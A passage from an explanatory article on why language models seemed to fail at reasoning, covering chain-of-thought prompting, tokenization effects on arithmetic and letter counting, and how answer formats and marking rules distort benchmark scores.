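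The phrase did not help with commonsense questions either. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model without the phrase chose exercise, the official answer. With the phrase, it listed regular exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep, then chose three of the five options. Kojima and colleagues thought much of the written reasoning was sensible even when the marking program rejected the answer. Some of the fall may therefore reflect the one-answer format, but nothing suggests the steps revealed knowledge the model had failed to use before.

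The wording of the phrase mattered mainly through whether it led the model to write steps. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on MultiArith, including these:

| Text at the start of the answer | MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
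| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| No added text | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

The opening "First," does not mention thinking, but a sentence that begins this way usually goes on to describe a step. Irrelevant openings had no benefit, so the gain did not come from just adding words to the prompt. Kojima and colleagues picked the best phrase on the same problems they used to report its score, which tends to inflate it. That can explain only a small part of the 61-point rise, since five of the other openings also passed 70%. Reynolds and McDonell had suggested the opening about splitting the problem into steps in 2021, but they did not measure its effect, and no one showed how much it could change a score until a year later.

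Most of the benefit came from getting the model to write steps at all, and searching for a better phrase brought much smaller gains. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had a language model propose new phrases and kept the one that made a collection of correct solutions most probable. The chosen phrase began "Let's work this out in a step by step way". With it, accuracy on MultiArith rose by 3.3 points to 82.0%, and accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.3 points to 43.0%, but chance could account for much of these small differences.

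Solved examples from an unrelated subject could have a similar effect. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 commonsense questions with written reasoning, then tested it on AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Its score rose from 22.4%, near the chance level of 20%, to 31.9%. Algebra examples raised it to 39.0%. The commonsense examples contained no algebra, so they must have helped by prompting the model to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer.

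### The same phrase on other models

The phrase did almost nothing for small models. This table compares models from the GPT-3 family on MultiArith.

| Model | Question only | With the phrase | Eight examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| Original GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 3.3% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
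| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

PaLM shows the same pattern on GSM8K. Adding the phrase raised the 8-billion-weight version's score from 2.1% to 2.4% and the full model's from 12.5% to 43.0%. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, which could make their scores lower than when they answered directly. This may also be why writing steps lowered accuracy in the 2021 study of the MATH dataset, where the model described as large had 13 billion weights.

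The original GPT-3 could already solve some multi-step problems in 2020, since different prompting raised its score from 3.3% to 44.3% without changing its weights. A tester who had seen only the 3.3% score would have badly underestimated it. "Let's think step by step" raised the original model's score only to 19.0%. With the same phrase, text-davinci-002 reached the famous 78.7%, and OpenAI's further training accounts for the difference between the two models.

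The results with solved examples suggest that that training both taught the model to respond to an instruction and improved the steps it wrote. Solved examples show a model what to write even if it has never learned to follow instructions, and they helped the original GPT-3 far more than the phrase did. Yet text-davinci-002 scored more than twice as high as the original with the same examples, so it must also have written better solutions. OpenAI had not published full details of the training data, but Kojima and colleagues argued from what was known that the data was not specially designed for multi-step reasoning.

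### Why written steps add computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text through a fixed series of layers. Each layer performs one round of calculation on the results of the layer before. Gopher has 80 layers and uses all of them for every token, whether it is completing a common phrase or answering a word problem. A longer question adds calculations within each layer, but these run in parallel, so the number of calculations that can build on one another stays the same.

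To answer Megan's problem directly, a model must add 11 and 5 and then divide the result by 8, all in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that there are 16 pieces, "16" becomes part of the text it reads when computing later tokens, so the division can start from a number already in the text. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens of working before its answer, the longest chain of dependent calculations grows from L steps to about L × (T + 1). With 80 layers and 50 tokens, that is an increase from 80 steps to about 4,080.

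Wei and colleagues ran three tests to separate this explanation from others, using PaLM and LaMDA, another Google model. In the first, the models wrote a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. They scored about the same as they had with no steps. The dots gave the models more tokens to process, but a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it cannot carry a result such as 16 to the next step.

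In the second test, the models wrote their reasoning after the answer, which did not help either. If the steps had worked merely by helping a model access relevant knowledge, examples with the reasoning after the answer should have helped too. In the third, the models wrote only an equation before the answer. This improved scores on one- and two-step problems but made little difference on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation was itself difficult. Writing the steps in words therefore helped with understanding the problem as well as with the arithmetic.

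Researchers have proved limits on what transformers can compute when they answer directly. The simplest example is parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, which Gwern tested on GPT-3. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for each internal number cannot compute parity in a single pass for strings of every length, whatever its weights. The proof first shows that such a transformer can do no more than a circuit of simple logic gates with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only moderately with the input. It then uses a theorem from the early 1980s, which shows that such circuits cannot compute parity.

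The limit no longer applies if the transformer can write intermediate results. For the string 1011, it can write "odd, odd, even, odd", one word per digit. Each word depends only on the previous word and the next digit: a 1 switches the word and a 0 repeats it. A small transformer can apply this rule to a string of any length if it can keep its place. More generally, a transformer that writes T steps can do any calculation that a circuit with about T gates can.

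These theorems depend on how precise the transformer's internal numbers can be. If precision can increase with the length of the string, some transformers can compute parity in a single pass by counting the ones. The limit then applies to harder tasks, such as following five objects through a long series of swaps, which a single pass cannot do if a standard assumption in complexity theory holds. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they do not rule out a correct direct answer on a short string. Nor do they show that training will find suitable weights when they exist.

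Experiments with coin flips fit this picture. A coin starts heads up, several named people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. This is parity in the form of a story. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM could answer directly when the test questions had as many people as the examples in its prompt, but failed when there were more. With written steps it did better on the longer questions, though less well than on the short ones. Text-davinci-002 scored 53.8% on questions with four people when it answered directly, close to the chance level of 50%, and 87.8% with the phrase. (These figures use the plainer of two prompts for extracting the answer, because the other produced a direct score far below chance.)

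Gwern's parity test also required a direct answer, so it is good evidence only about what GPT-3 could compute in a single pass.

### What the phrase does for later models

By 2024, the phrase seemed to have stopped working. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested it on six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They chose 150 questions by hand from each of five benchmarks to avoid the faulty items they had found in such collections. Averaged over all models and questions, the phrase changed accuracy by 0%. The largest gain on any one benchmark, 2.78 points on a set of number problems, was not statistically significant. They also tried four other prompting techniques, such as adding an emotional appeal or asking the model to play an expert. Only repeating the question helped significantly, and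 only for the two Llama 3 models.

The replication by Vaugrante and colleagues does not contradict the 2022 arithmetic results, because it used a different baseline. Kojima and colleagues' baseline made the model answer immediately. Vaugrante and colleagues required only that the final answer follow a marker, so the models could write freely before it. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the phrase and 931 with it, and its accuracy hardly changed. Two of the five benchmarks also tested commonsense, where Kojima and colleagues had found no gain either. The replication shows that a prompting trick can stop helping when models change. Longer default answers may not fully explain this, because GPT-3.5 often answered briefly without the phrase and still showed no significant gain with it.

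A larger comparison, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 models on 20 datasets, once telling them to answer immediately and once telling them to reason in steps. Compared with answering immediately, reasoning in steps raised GSM8K scores by as much as 66.9 points. It made little or no difference on commonsense, reading comprehension and general language questions. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

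Sprague and colleagues also went through more than 4,600 conference papers and found 110 that compared answers with and without written steps. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. They then split mathematical and logical problems into planning, such as turning a story into equations, and execution, which is solving them. Written steps helped mainly with execution, and passing the model's plan to a conventional solver program worked better still. The fixed-computation account would lead us to expect this, since a single pass falls short on long calculations.

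The two 2024 studies together suggest that writing out steps still helped with arithmetic, but that models had less need of an instruction to do so. Reasoning models write long chains of thought unprompted, so adding the phrase should matter less for them than how many tokens they are allowed to write. They can still make errors when they are prevented from writing any steps, as testers found with GPT-5.2.

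McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, went further, arguing that almost all improvement in reasoning since GPT-4 came from building such prompting into the models, through either hidden instructions or training. Their evidence comes from PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false logic puzzles. Each puzzle contains made-up facts and rules, some irrelevant, and the model must combine one to three of the rules to reach the answer. Models cannot have memorised the puzzles because the program generates new ones each time. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens the model wrote.

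| Model | No instruction | Told to reason in steps | One worked example | Best result with any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (December 2023) | 83% (2) | 75% (123) | 94% (92) | 99% (250) |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 93% (300) | 93% (430) | 93% (397) | 95% (707) |
| Claude 3 Opus (August 2024) | 83% (316) | 84% (412) | 85% (255) | 97% (455) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (August 2024) | 73% (88) | 86% (271) | 92% (206) | 98% (423) |

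Without instructions, GPT-4 usually wrote a single word, while GPT-4o wrote several hundred tokens and scored ten points higher. When given one worked example, GPT-4 matched GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o's advantage on these puzzles could therefore come entirely from writing steps by default.

This is not enough evidence for the wider claim. GPT-4 had already reached 99% with its best prompt, so the puzzles were too easy to show whether later models reasoned better. Writing more did not reliably help either. GPT-4 scored lower when told to reason in steps than when it answered in one word, though the results varied enough that this could be noise. Claude 3 Opus wrote over 300 tokens and only matched the score of GPT-4's one-word answers. The study covered nine months and included no reasoning models. Models have since advanced far beyond those of August 2024, so the stall in the title describes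 a short period at most.

McGinness and Baumgartner also group together hidden instructions and training a model to write steps. A hidden instruction leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas training can change both how often the model writes steps and how good they are. Token counts cannot distinguish between the two. Training can make a large difference, as the GPT-3 family shows. With the same eight worked examples in the prompt, the original model solved 44.3% of MultiArith and text-davinci-002 solved 93.0%. Both models wrote steps, so the habit of writing them cannot explain the gap.

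## Which failures came from the way text is split into tokens?

In 2024, most language models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. The popular explanation was that models receive tokens rather than letters, and that a token such as "berry" does not show its spelling. Writing out steps cannot fully make up for this if the model misreads the word at the start. Experiments support the explanation for some failures, especially in long addition, where testers changed the tokens but not the model's weights. For counting, it is at best a partial explanation, because models also lose count when every item is a separate token.

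### How a tokenizer splits a word and a number

Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. The procedure starts with single characters as its only tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and merges that pair everywhere in the collection. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

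The table applies a short, invented list of merges to "strawberry".

| Merge | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y |
| s + t | st, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y |
| e + r | st, r, a, w, b, er, r, y |
| st + r | str, a, w, b, er, r, y |
| a + w | str, aw, b, er, r, y |
| b + er | str, aw, ber, r, y |
| r + y | str, aw, ber, ry |
| ber + ry | str, aw, berry |

The software replaces each token with an identification number, which the model uses to look up a list of learned numbers called an embedding. Here the model receives three embeddings, and the identification number for "berry" does not show that the token contains two r's. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses the same word to point out that the split also depends on the model.

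A model can still learn spelling from its training text. Kaushal and Mahowald, cited in *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), thought that models pick up letters because related strings are split in different ways. A plural ending or a typo, for example, can change how a word is split. According to the blog post *The "spelling miracle"*, Kaushal and Mahowald could tell more than 94% of the time whether a token contained a given letter by using its embedding from GPT-J, an open model. Models differ in how much they learn. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), Llama 3 with 8 billion weights spelled 94.41% of single tokens exactly right, while Amber, with 6.7 billion weights, spelled 58.86%.

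Byte-pair encoding splits numbers inconsistently, because a number gets its own token only if it was common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary. A vocabulary may contain 710 but not 711. OpenAI made the splits consistent in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by giving every string of one to three digits its own token and cutting longer numbers into groups of three from the left. The number 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, whereas a person would group it from the right, as 8,302,080. A token's value then depends on how many digits follow it. The token 830 stands for 8,300,000 in 8302080, but it would stand for 83,000,000 if the number had one more digit at the end.

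Early users of GPT-3 suspected that tokens caused its poor rhymes and its spelling mistakes, such as a wrong answer about which African countries have names beginning with K. The poor rhymes could also have come from its inability to revise. If it ends a line with "orange", it is stuck with a word that has almost no rhymes. Both explanations rest on observations rather than experiments, and the observations don't show which is right. ChatGPT and later models rhyme readily, although they still read tokens rather than single letters.

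### Regrouping digits in long addition

Singh and Strouse used commas to change how numbers were split into tokens, without access to the tokenizer. No token in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so 8,302,080 must be split at the commas into "8", "302" and "080". They gave each model 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, after eight solved examples in the same format, and used greedy decoding.

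| Model (March 2023 version) | No commas, grouped from the left | Commas, grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

The model's weights are the same across each row, so adding commas to the numbers corrected most of the failures. One of the sums shows why the grouping of digits matters.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
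| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each token in the sum covers the same decimal places as the tokens above it. The last column is 080 + 456 = 536, the middle one is 302 + 529 = 831, and the first is 8 + 3 = 11. Each column can be added separately, apart from a possible carry of 1 from the column to its right.

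When digits are grouped from the left, the tokens in the sum no longer line up with the tokens in the numbers being added, because the sum has one more digit. The 3 in the token 315 comes from adding the final digits of 830 and 352, plus a carry from 208 and 945. To produce 315, a model has to combine digits from two different columns of tokens.

The pattern of GPT-3.5's errors fits this account. Singh and Strouse tested the model on a larger set of 1,300 addition problems. With digits grouped from the left, it made only 56 errors on the 900 problems where the sum had as many digits as the longer number being added. When the sum was longer than both numbers, accuracy fell to 8.25%. In 91.25% of these problems, GPT-3.5 got the first three digits right but missed the fourth, which is the first digit of the answer's second token. With digits grouped from the right, it made only 25 errors on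 the full set.

Accuracy showed no trend with the number of carries, which suggests that the length of the sum was not just a stand-in for difficulty, even though a sum longer than the numbers being added always involves a final carry. Singh and Strouse also tested whether commas helped for reasons other than grouping. The familiarity of numbers written with commas does not seem to explain the gain, because unusual forms such as 8#302#080 worked about as well. Nor does the extra computation that more tokens allow, because adding spaces around the plus and equals signs, or putting separators in the left-grouped positions, added tokens without recovering the lost accuracy.

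GPT-3.5 could even regroup the digits itself. When the examples in the prompt restated each problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well on plain numbers as on numbers that came with commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less, so the model needed to write out the restated problem too. PaLM and the first two generations of Llama avoid the misalignment by using one token per digit, but GPT-3.5 could add correctly with a changed prompt and the same tokenizer.

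Newer models reduced the problem, but not steadily. The gap between the two groupings was small in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo that November. The tests end there, so they do not show whether a 2026 model that answers directly still has this weakness. A model can avoid the weakness by restating the problem with commas or running a line of code.

### Counting letters whole, separated and step by step

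Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, used a similar method for letters, asking GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. The tokenizer merges two to four letters at a time in an unbroken string. Spaces or commas separate the letters, but each letter may still merge with the space or comma next to it. Putting every letter in quotation marks, with commas between, gives each letter its own token. The table shows accuracy over 1,000 strings per condition.

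| How the string is written | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, counted in steps | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, counted in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Separated by spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Separated by commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Each letter in quotation marks | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

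On the shorter strings, separating the letters raised accuracy by about 21 points, counting in steps raised it by about 16, and doing both raised it by 67. The model apparently had trouble both reading the letters and keeping a running total, so fixing only one problem had limited effect. On the longer strings, neither change helped by itself, and with both, GPT-4o mini was still wrong 44% of the time.

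Counting letters is easier in ordinary words, because they are shorter and a model may have learned how they are spelled. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked nine models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on the plain question, and the eight open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. When told to reason before answering, GPT-4o came close to 100%. A model that reasons about a word can spell it out first and then count from its own text, so nobody had to separate the letters for it.

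The same thing works with two short requests. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) first asks for all the letters of "strawberry" in order, then asks how many r's the list contains, and reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly answered three. Anthropic built a version of this into Claude. According to *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), the instructions Claude received at the start of a conversation told it to count letters by "assigning a number to each" before replying. Users who compared the published instructions noticed that the line was gone from Claude 4 onward, which suggests Anthropic no longer thought it necessary.

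Changing the prompt was enough for GPT-4o on ordinary words. Some weaker models improved with training. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on letter counting, with worked reasoning in the training answers, and its score rose from 34.6% to 70.4% with the same tokenizer. The training did not carry over well to similar questions. The model's accuracy at giving the total number of letters in a word fell from 74.6% to 64.4%.

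### Counting errors that tokens do not explain

Xu and Ma also tried to test the token explanation directly by forcing the tokenizers of open models to split the word in question into single letters. Scores stayed about the same or fell, so they concluded that the explanation was wrong. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest the narrower conclusion that separate letters help a great deal when a model keeps a running total but do little otherwise. Forced splitting also produces input unlike most of a model's training data, which could cancel out some of the benefit.

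The pattern of errors also suggests that counting is the problem. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that models made most of their mistakes on letters that occur more than once in a word. This could mean that a model knows "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two. It could also mean that the model fails to add up what it knows, or that it defaults to "one" because that is the usual answer. The paper favours the counting explanation, but the pattern of errors alone can't show which explanation is right.

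Uzan and Pinter compared these factors on a much larger set of words, with seven models. When models counted letters, the number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.05 on average). The correlations with the correct count (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21) were stronger. Tokens had a clearer effect on questions about position, such as where the first "e" in "cheese" is. Models did worse on these when the letter was inside a long token. GPT-4o answered 89.45% of the counting questions correctly, but 64.65% of those about a letter's first position. A token's embedding may therefore carry more information about which letters it contains than about their order.

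If the letters are available inside the model, the failure must happen later. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for this later failure in models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They asked for letter counts of one, two or three and took the model's most probable next token as its answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. The probes recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, even for words they had not been trained on.

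In the last layers, the models shifted probability away from the correct count and toward a stock answer, which for one version of Qwen 2.5 was nearly always "1". A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model could use it, and the probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that these models fail because they have no information about letters. Datta and colleagues found no improvement between their smaller and larger models, but GPT-4o's scores show that much larger models do better.

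Another way to test the explanation is to have models count things that are already separate tokens. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list of the word "apple" repeated ten times, each exactly one token. Three miscounted. Two versions of Llama 3.2 answered 8 and 14, and the smallest Qwen 2.5 answered 8. Putting commas between the words corrected two of the three. Unlike the commas in long addition, these did not repair a bad split, because each word was already its own token.

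Here too a probe could recover the correct number, and Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to one component late in the network. Disabling that component changed the answer. But the probe may have detected the prompt's length rather than a count, because each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer.

Larger models fail too. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 126 model variants, including leading commercial ones, by asking how many times "a" appears in a list such as "a, a, a". The lists started at around 32 items and grew longer until the average error reached 5% of the length. Every model had a limit far below the amount of text it could accept.

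A model usually counted exactly below its counting limit, but above it often gave round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was very different. If merged tokens caused this limit, it should depend on the number of tokens. But Dai and Fan found that changing the repeated letter or the separator could move the limit considerably while hardly changing the number of tokens.

Reasoning versions of the same models used several times as many tokens but improved little, and some did worse. This failure is harder to attribute to a bad prompt than the strawberry error was. However, the prompt asked for a single number, and the testers had switched tools off. A model made to number every item, or allowed to run code, might count much longer lists. The study establishes that current models cannot reliably count a long list by reading it, even when tokenization does not obscure the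 items.

### The same questions in 2026

The strongest models now answer the strawberry question correctly, but that is weak evidence that they can count letters in general. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents signs that developers trained recent models on that question. In November 2025, leading models still failed on close variants. Gemini, for instance, gave a wrong count when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r. These examples came from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they show that such errors still happened but not how often.

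*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights, which are well behind the best commercial systems. Several almost always correctly judged whether a string contained a given letter. When asked for the length of a string, the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 scored 95.8% after four examples, while the 2-billion-weight version scored 69.8%.

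These tests also give new evidence that tokenization affects accuracy. Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same length. The random strings should be harder because they are unfamiliar, but they split into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 letters against 3.2 for English. Most comparisons showed no significant difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. When the models did not reason first, their accuracy on the length of English words also fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. This is weaker evidence because words with more tokens are usually longer too.

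All eight models did badly on a task that gave them a text of 200 to 500 words and asked them to copy out the characters between two numbered positions. The best score was 6.75%, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning and four solved examples. Tokens hide the position of each character, but the model must also keep count over a text that averages more than 2,000 characters, so it is unclear from the scores which difficulty caused the failures.

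## Which failures came from the way answers were asked for or marked?

A tester can change a model's score by asking for the answer differently, even if the question stays the same. For example, in the experiments that made "Let's think step by step" famous, Kojima and colleagues ran zero-shot tests on text-davinci-002 with two prompt endings. One specified the form of the answer, like the request for Arabic numerals in Megan's candy problem, and the other was "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, the model scored 12.7% with the first ending and 54.3% with the second.

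| Task | Direct answer, form named | Direct answer, plain ending | Written steps, form named | Written steps, plain ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7% | 54.3% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| Coin Flip | 12.8% | 53.8% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| Date Understanding | 49.3% | 33.6% | 67.5% | 61.8% |
| AddSub | 72.2% | 77.0% | 69.6% | 74.7% |

Like GPT-3's zero on Word-in-Context, 12.7% is far below the chance level of about 50%, so the marking program probably failed to recognise many of the replies. The score with the plain ending, 54.3%, is close to chance, so that ending fixed the measurement but did not reveal any ability.

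The plain ending also removed an apparent gain from written steps on StrategyQA. Written steps raised the score by 42 points when the prompt's ending named the answer format, but lowered it by two with the plain ending. On Coin Flip, written steps added at least 34 points with either ending, so that gain is real. The plain ending isn't better on every task, though, since it lowered the score without written steps on Date Understanding by almost 16 points.

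### Three ways to collect an answer

If the model answers in free text, a program has to extract the answer. Kojima and colleagues' program took the first text that fitted the expected format. It took 375 from "probably 375 and 376", and on multiple-choice questions it took the first capital letter, so it could record "A good choice would be D" as A.

Testers can avoid much of this by labelling the options and asking for a letter or number. The model then needs the additional skill of connecting each label with its content, and it may favour one label whatever the question. Showing the options in both orders and averaging the results helps correct for this bias.

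The tester can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the candidate answers instead of having it write a reply, as in many of the tests of GPT-3 and Gopher. This always produces an answer, but *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes one reason it can be the wrong one. In one example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little of the remaining probability, so "puddle" can score higher.

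Their remedy is to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.3% after the question and 0.03% after the neutral phrase, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.1% and 0.001%. The question makes "puddle" ten times as likely and "whirlpool bath" a hundred times as likely, so the corrected rule picks "whirlpool bath".

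The table shows how the full-size GPT-3 scored under different rules, with the same weights and questions across each row. For the last column, the tester left out the question and took the option that was most probable after the neutral phrase.

| Dataset | Chance level | Highest probability | Average per token | Corrected | Question left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% | 10.6% |
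| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% | 43.5% |
| ARC-Easy | About 25% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% | 36.2% |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, changing the rule raised GPT-3's score from a little above chance to 58%. Picking the most common phrase scored only 10.6% (last column), so the right answers in this dataset tend to be uncommon phrases, which the correction favours. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the common phrases are right more often than chance, and the correction lowered the score. Some of the change in both directions may therefore come from how the test writers worded their options.

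Holtzman and colleagues also ran a test that removes competition between phrases. Some questions in their collection ask for the more plausible cause of an event, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. They compared how probable the same sentence about the bar was after each cause, instead of comparing the probabilities of the two causes. All the scoring rules did well on this test, which is good evidence that competing phrases had caused errors on these questions.

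*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) also explains how a tester can rule out synonyms as the cause of a wrong answer. Synonyms can change the model's choice only when the probability it gives to unlisted answers is at least as large as the gap between its top two options. If a model gives "puddle" 50%, "whirlpool bath" 20% and unlisted answers 25%, "puddle" would still win even if all of that 25% belonged to synonyms for the bath, because the bath's total would be only 45%.

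### Formatting alone

Even punctuation can change a score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the layout of few-shot prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the instructions, examples and example order fixed, and changed only details such as whether "Passage" was in capitals, whether a colon or a line break followed it, and whether the options were labelled with letters or Roman numerals.

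With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. Comparing the best and worst of ten exaggerates the difference somewhat, but chance can't explain the largest gap, 76 points for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. Layout still mattered with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions.

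These gaps arose at least partly because the models chose different answers under different layouts. Sclar and colleagues mainly scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the valid answers, which gives an answer to every question without having to find it in the output. When they instead required the output to begin with the right answer, the gaps grew because strict marking added further losses.

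No prompt layout was best for every model. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points, switching to another layout put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. If a paper reports only one layout, a low score can therefore reflect a poor match between model and prompt rather than a weak model.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In the summer of 2023, many users thought that GPT-4 had got worse, and a study seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of the model. They asked both versions whether numbers such as 17077 are prime, with an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy on 500 questions fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version.

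All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They excluded any number with a factor below 30 so that the last digit could not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the default guess had changed.

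Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own and published new results in October.

| GPT-4 version | Primes judged correctly | Composites judged correctly | All 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version's score of 84% on this test is much better than guessing, but a simple rule based on last digits would score about the same. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these end in an even digit or a 5. The rule would call numbers with those endings composite and everything else prime. It would also call every number in Narayanan and Kapoor's set prime, which is nearly what the March version did. This agreement doesn't prove that GPT-4 was following such a rule, but the 84% score is not evidence that it did anything more. In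 one answer, the March version listed all the primes it needed to check against 19997 and then declared that none of them divided it, without showing any division.

The result from Chen and colleagues' other mathematics task is harder to dismiss. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1, as 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10 and then to 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, while its average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. So the June version was no worse at answering directly, but it no longer wrote out its work when told to.

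Narayanan and Kapoor said in a talk that October that "slightly different prompts" were needed to bring out GPT-4's capability. That may be true of the happy numbers, but neither team reported a prompt that got the June version to write the steps and recover the score. The March version's success does not show that such a prompt exists, because the two versions differed in training.

The coding results answer the question more clearly, because Chen and colleagues changed only the marking. They first sent each version's solutions to 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic judge. The March version's code ran and passed on 52% of the problems, and the June version's on 10%. The June version had wrapped its code in quotation marks used for display on web pages, which made the file invalid. Once Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the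 March version still passed 52%. The June version therefore wrote better programs, though it disobeyed an instruction to write only code, which matters to anyone whose software depends on getting only code back.

The same kind of fault made the March version look worse on another task. A question-answering program built around GPT-4 required replies in a fixed layout and returned an error message for anything else. The March version scored 1.2% and the June version 37.8%, but at least one of the March version's rejected replies contained the right answer.

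### Can a model tell whether a sentence is grammatical?

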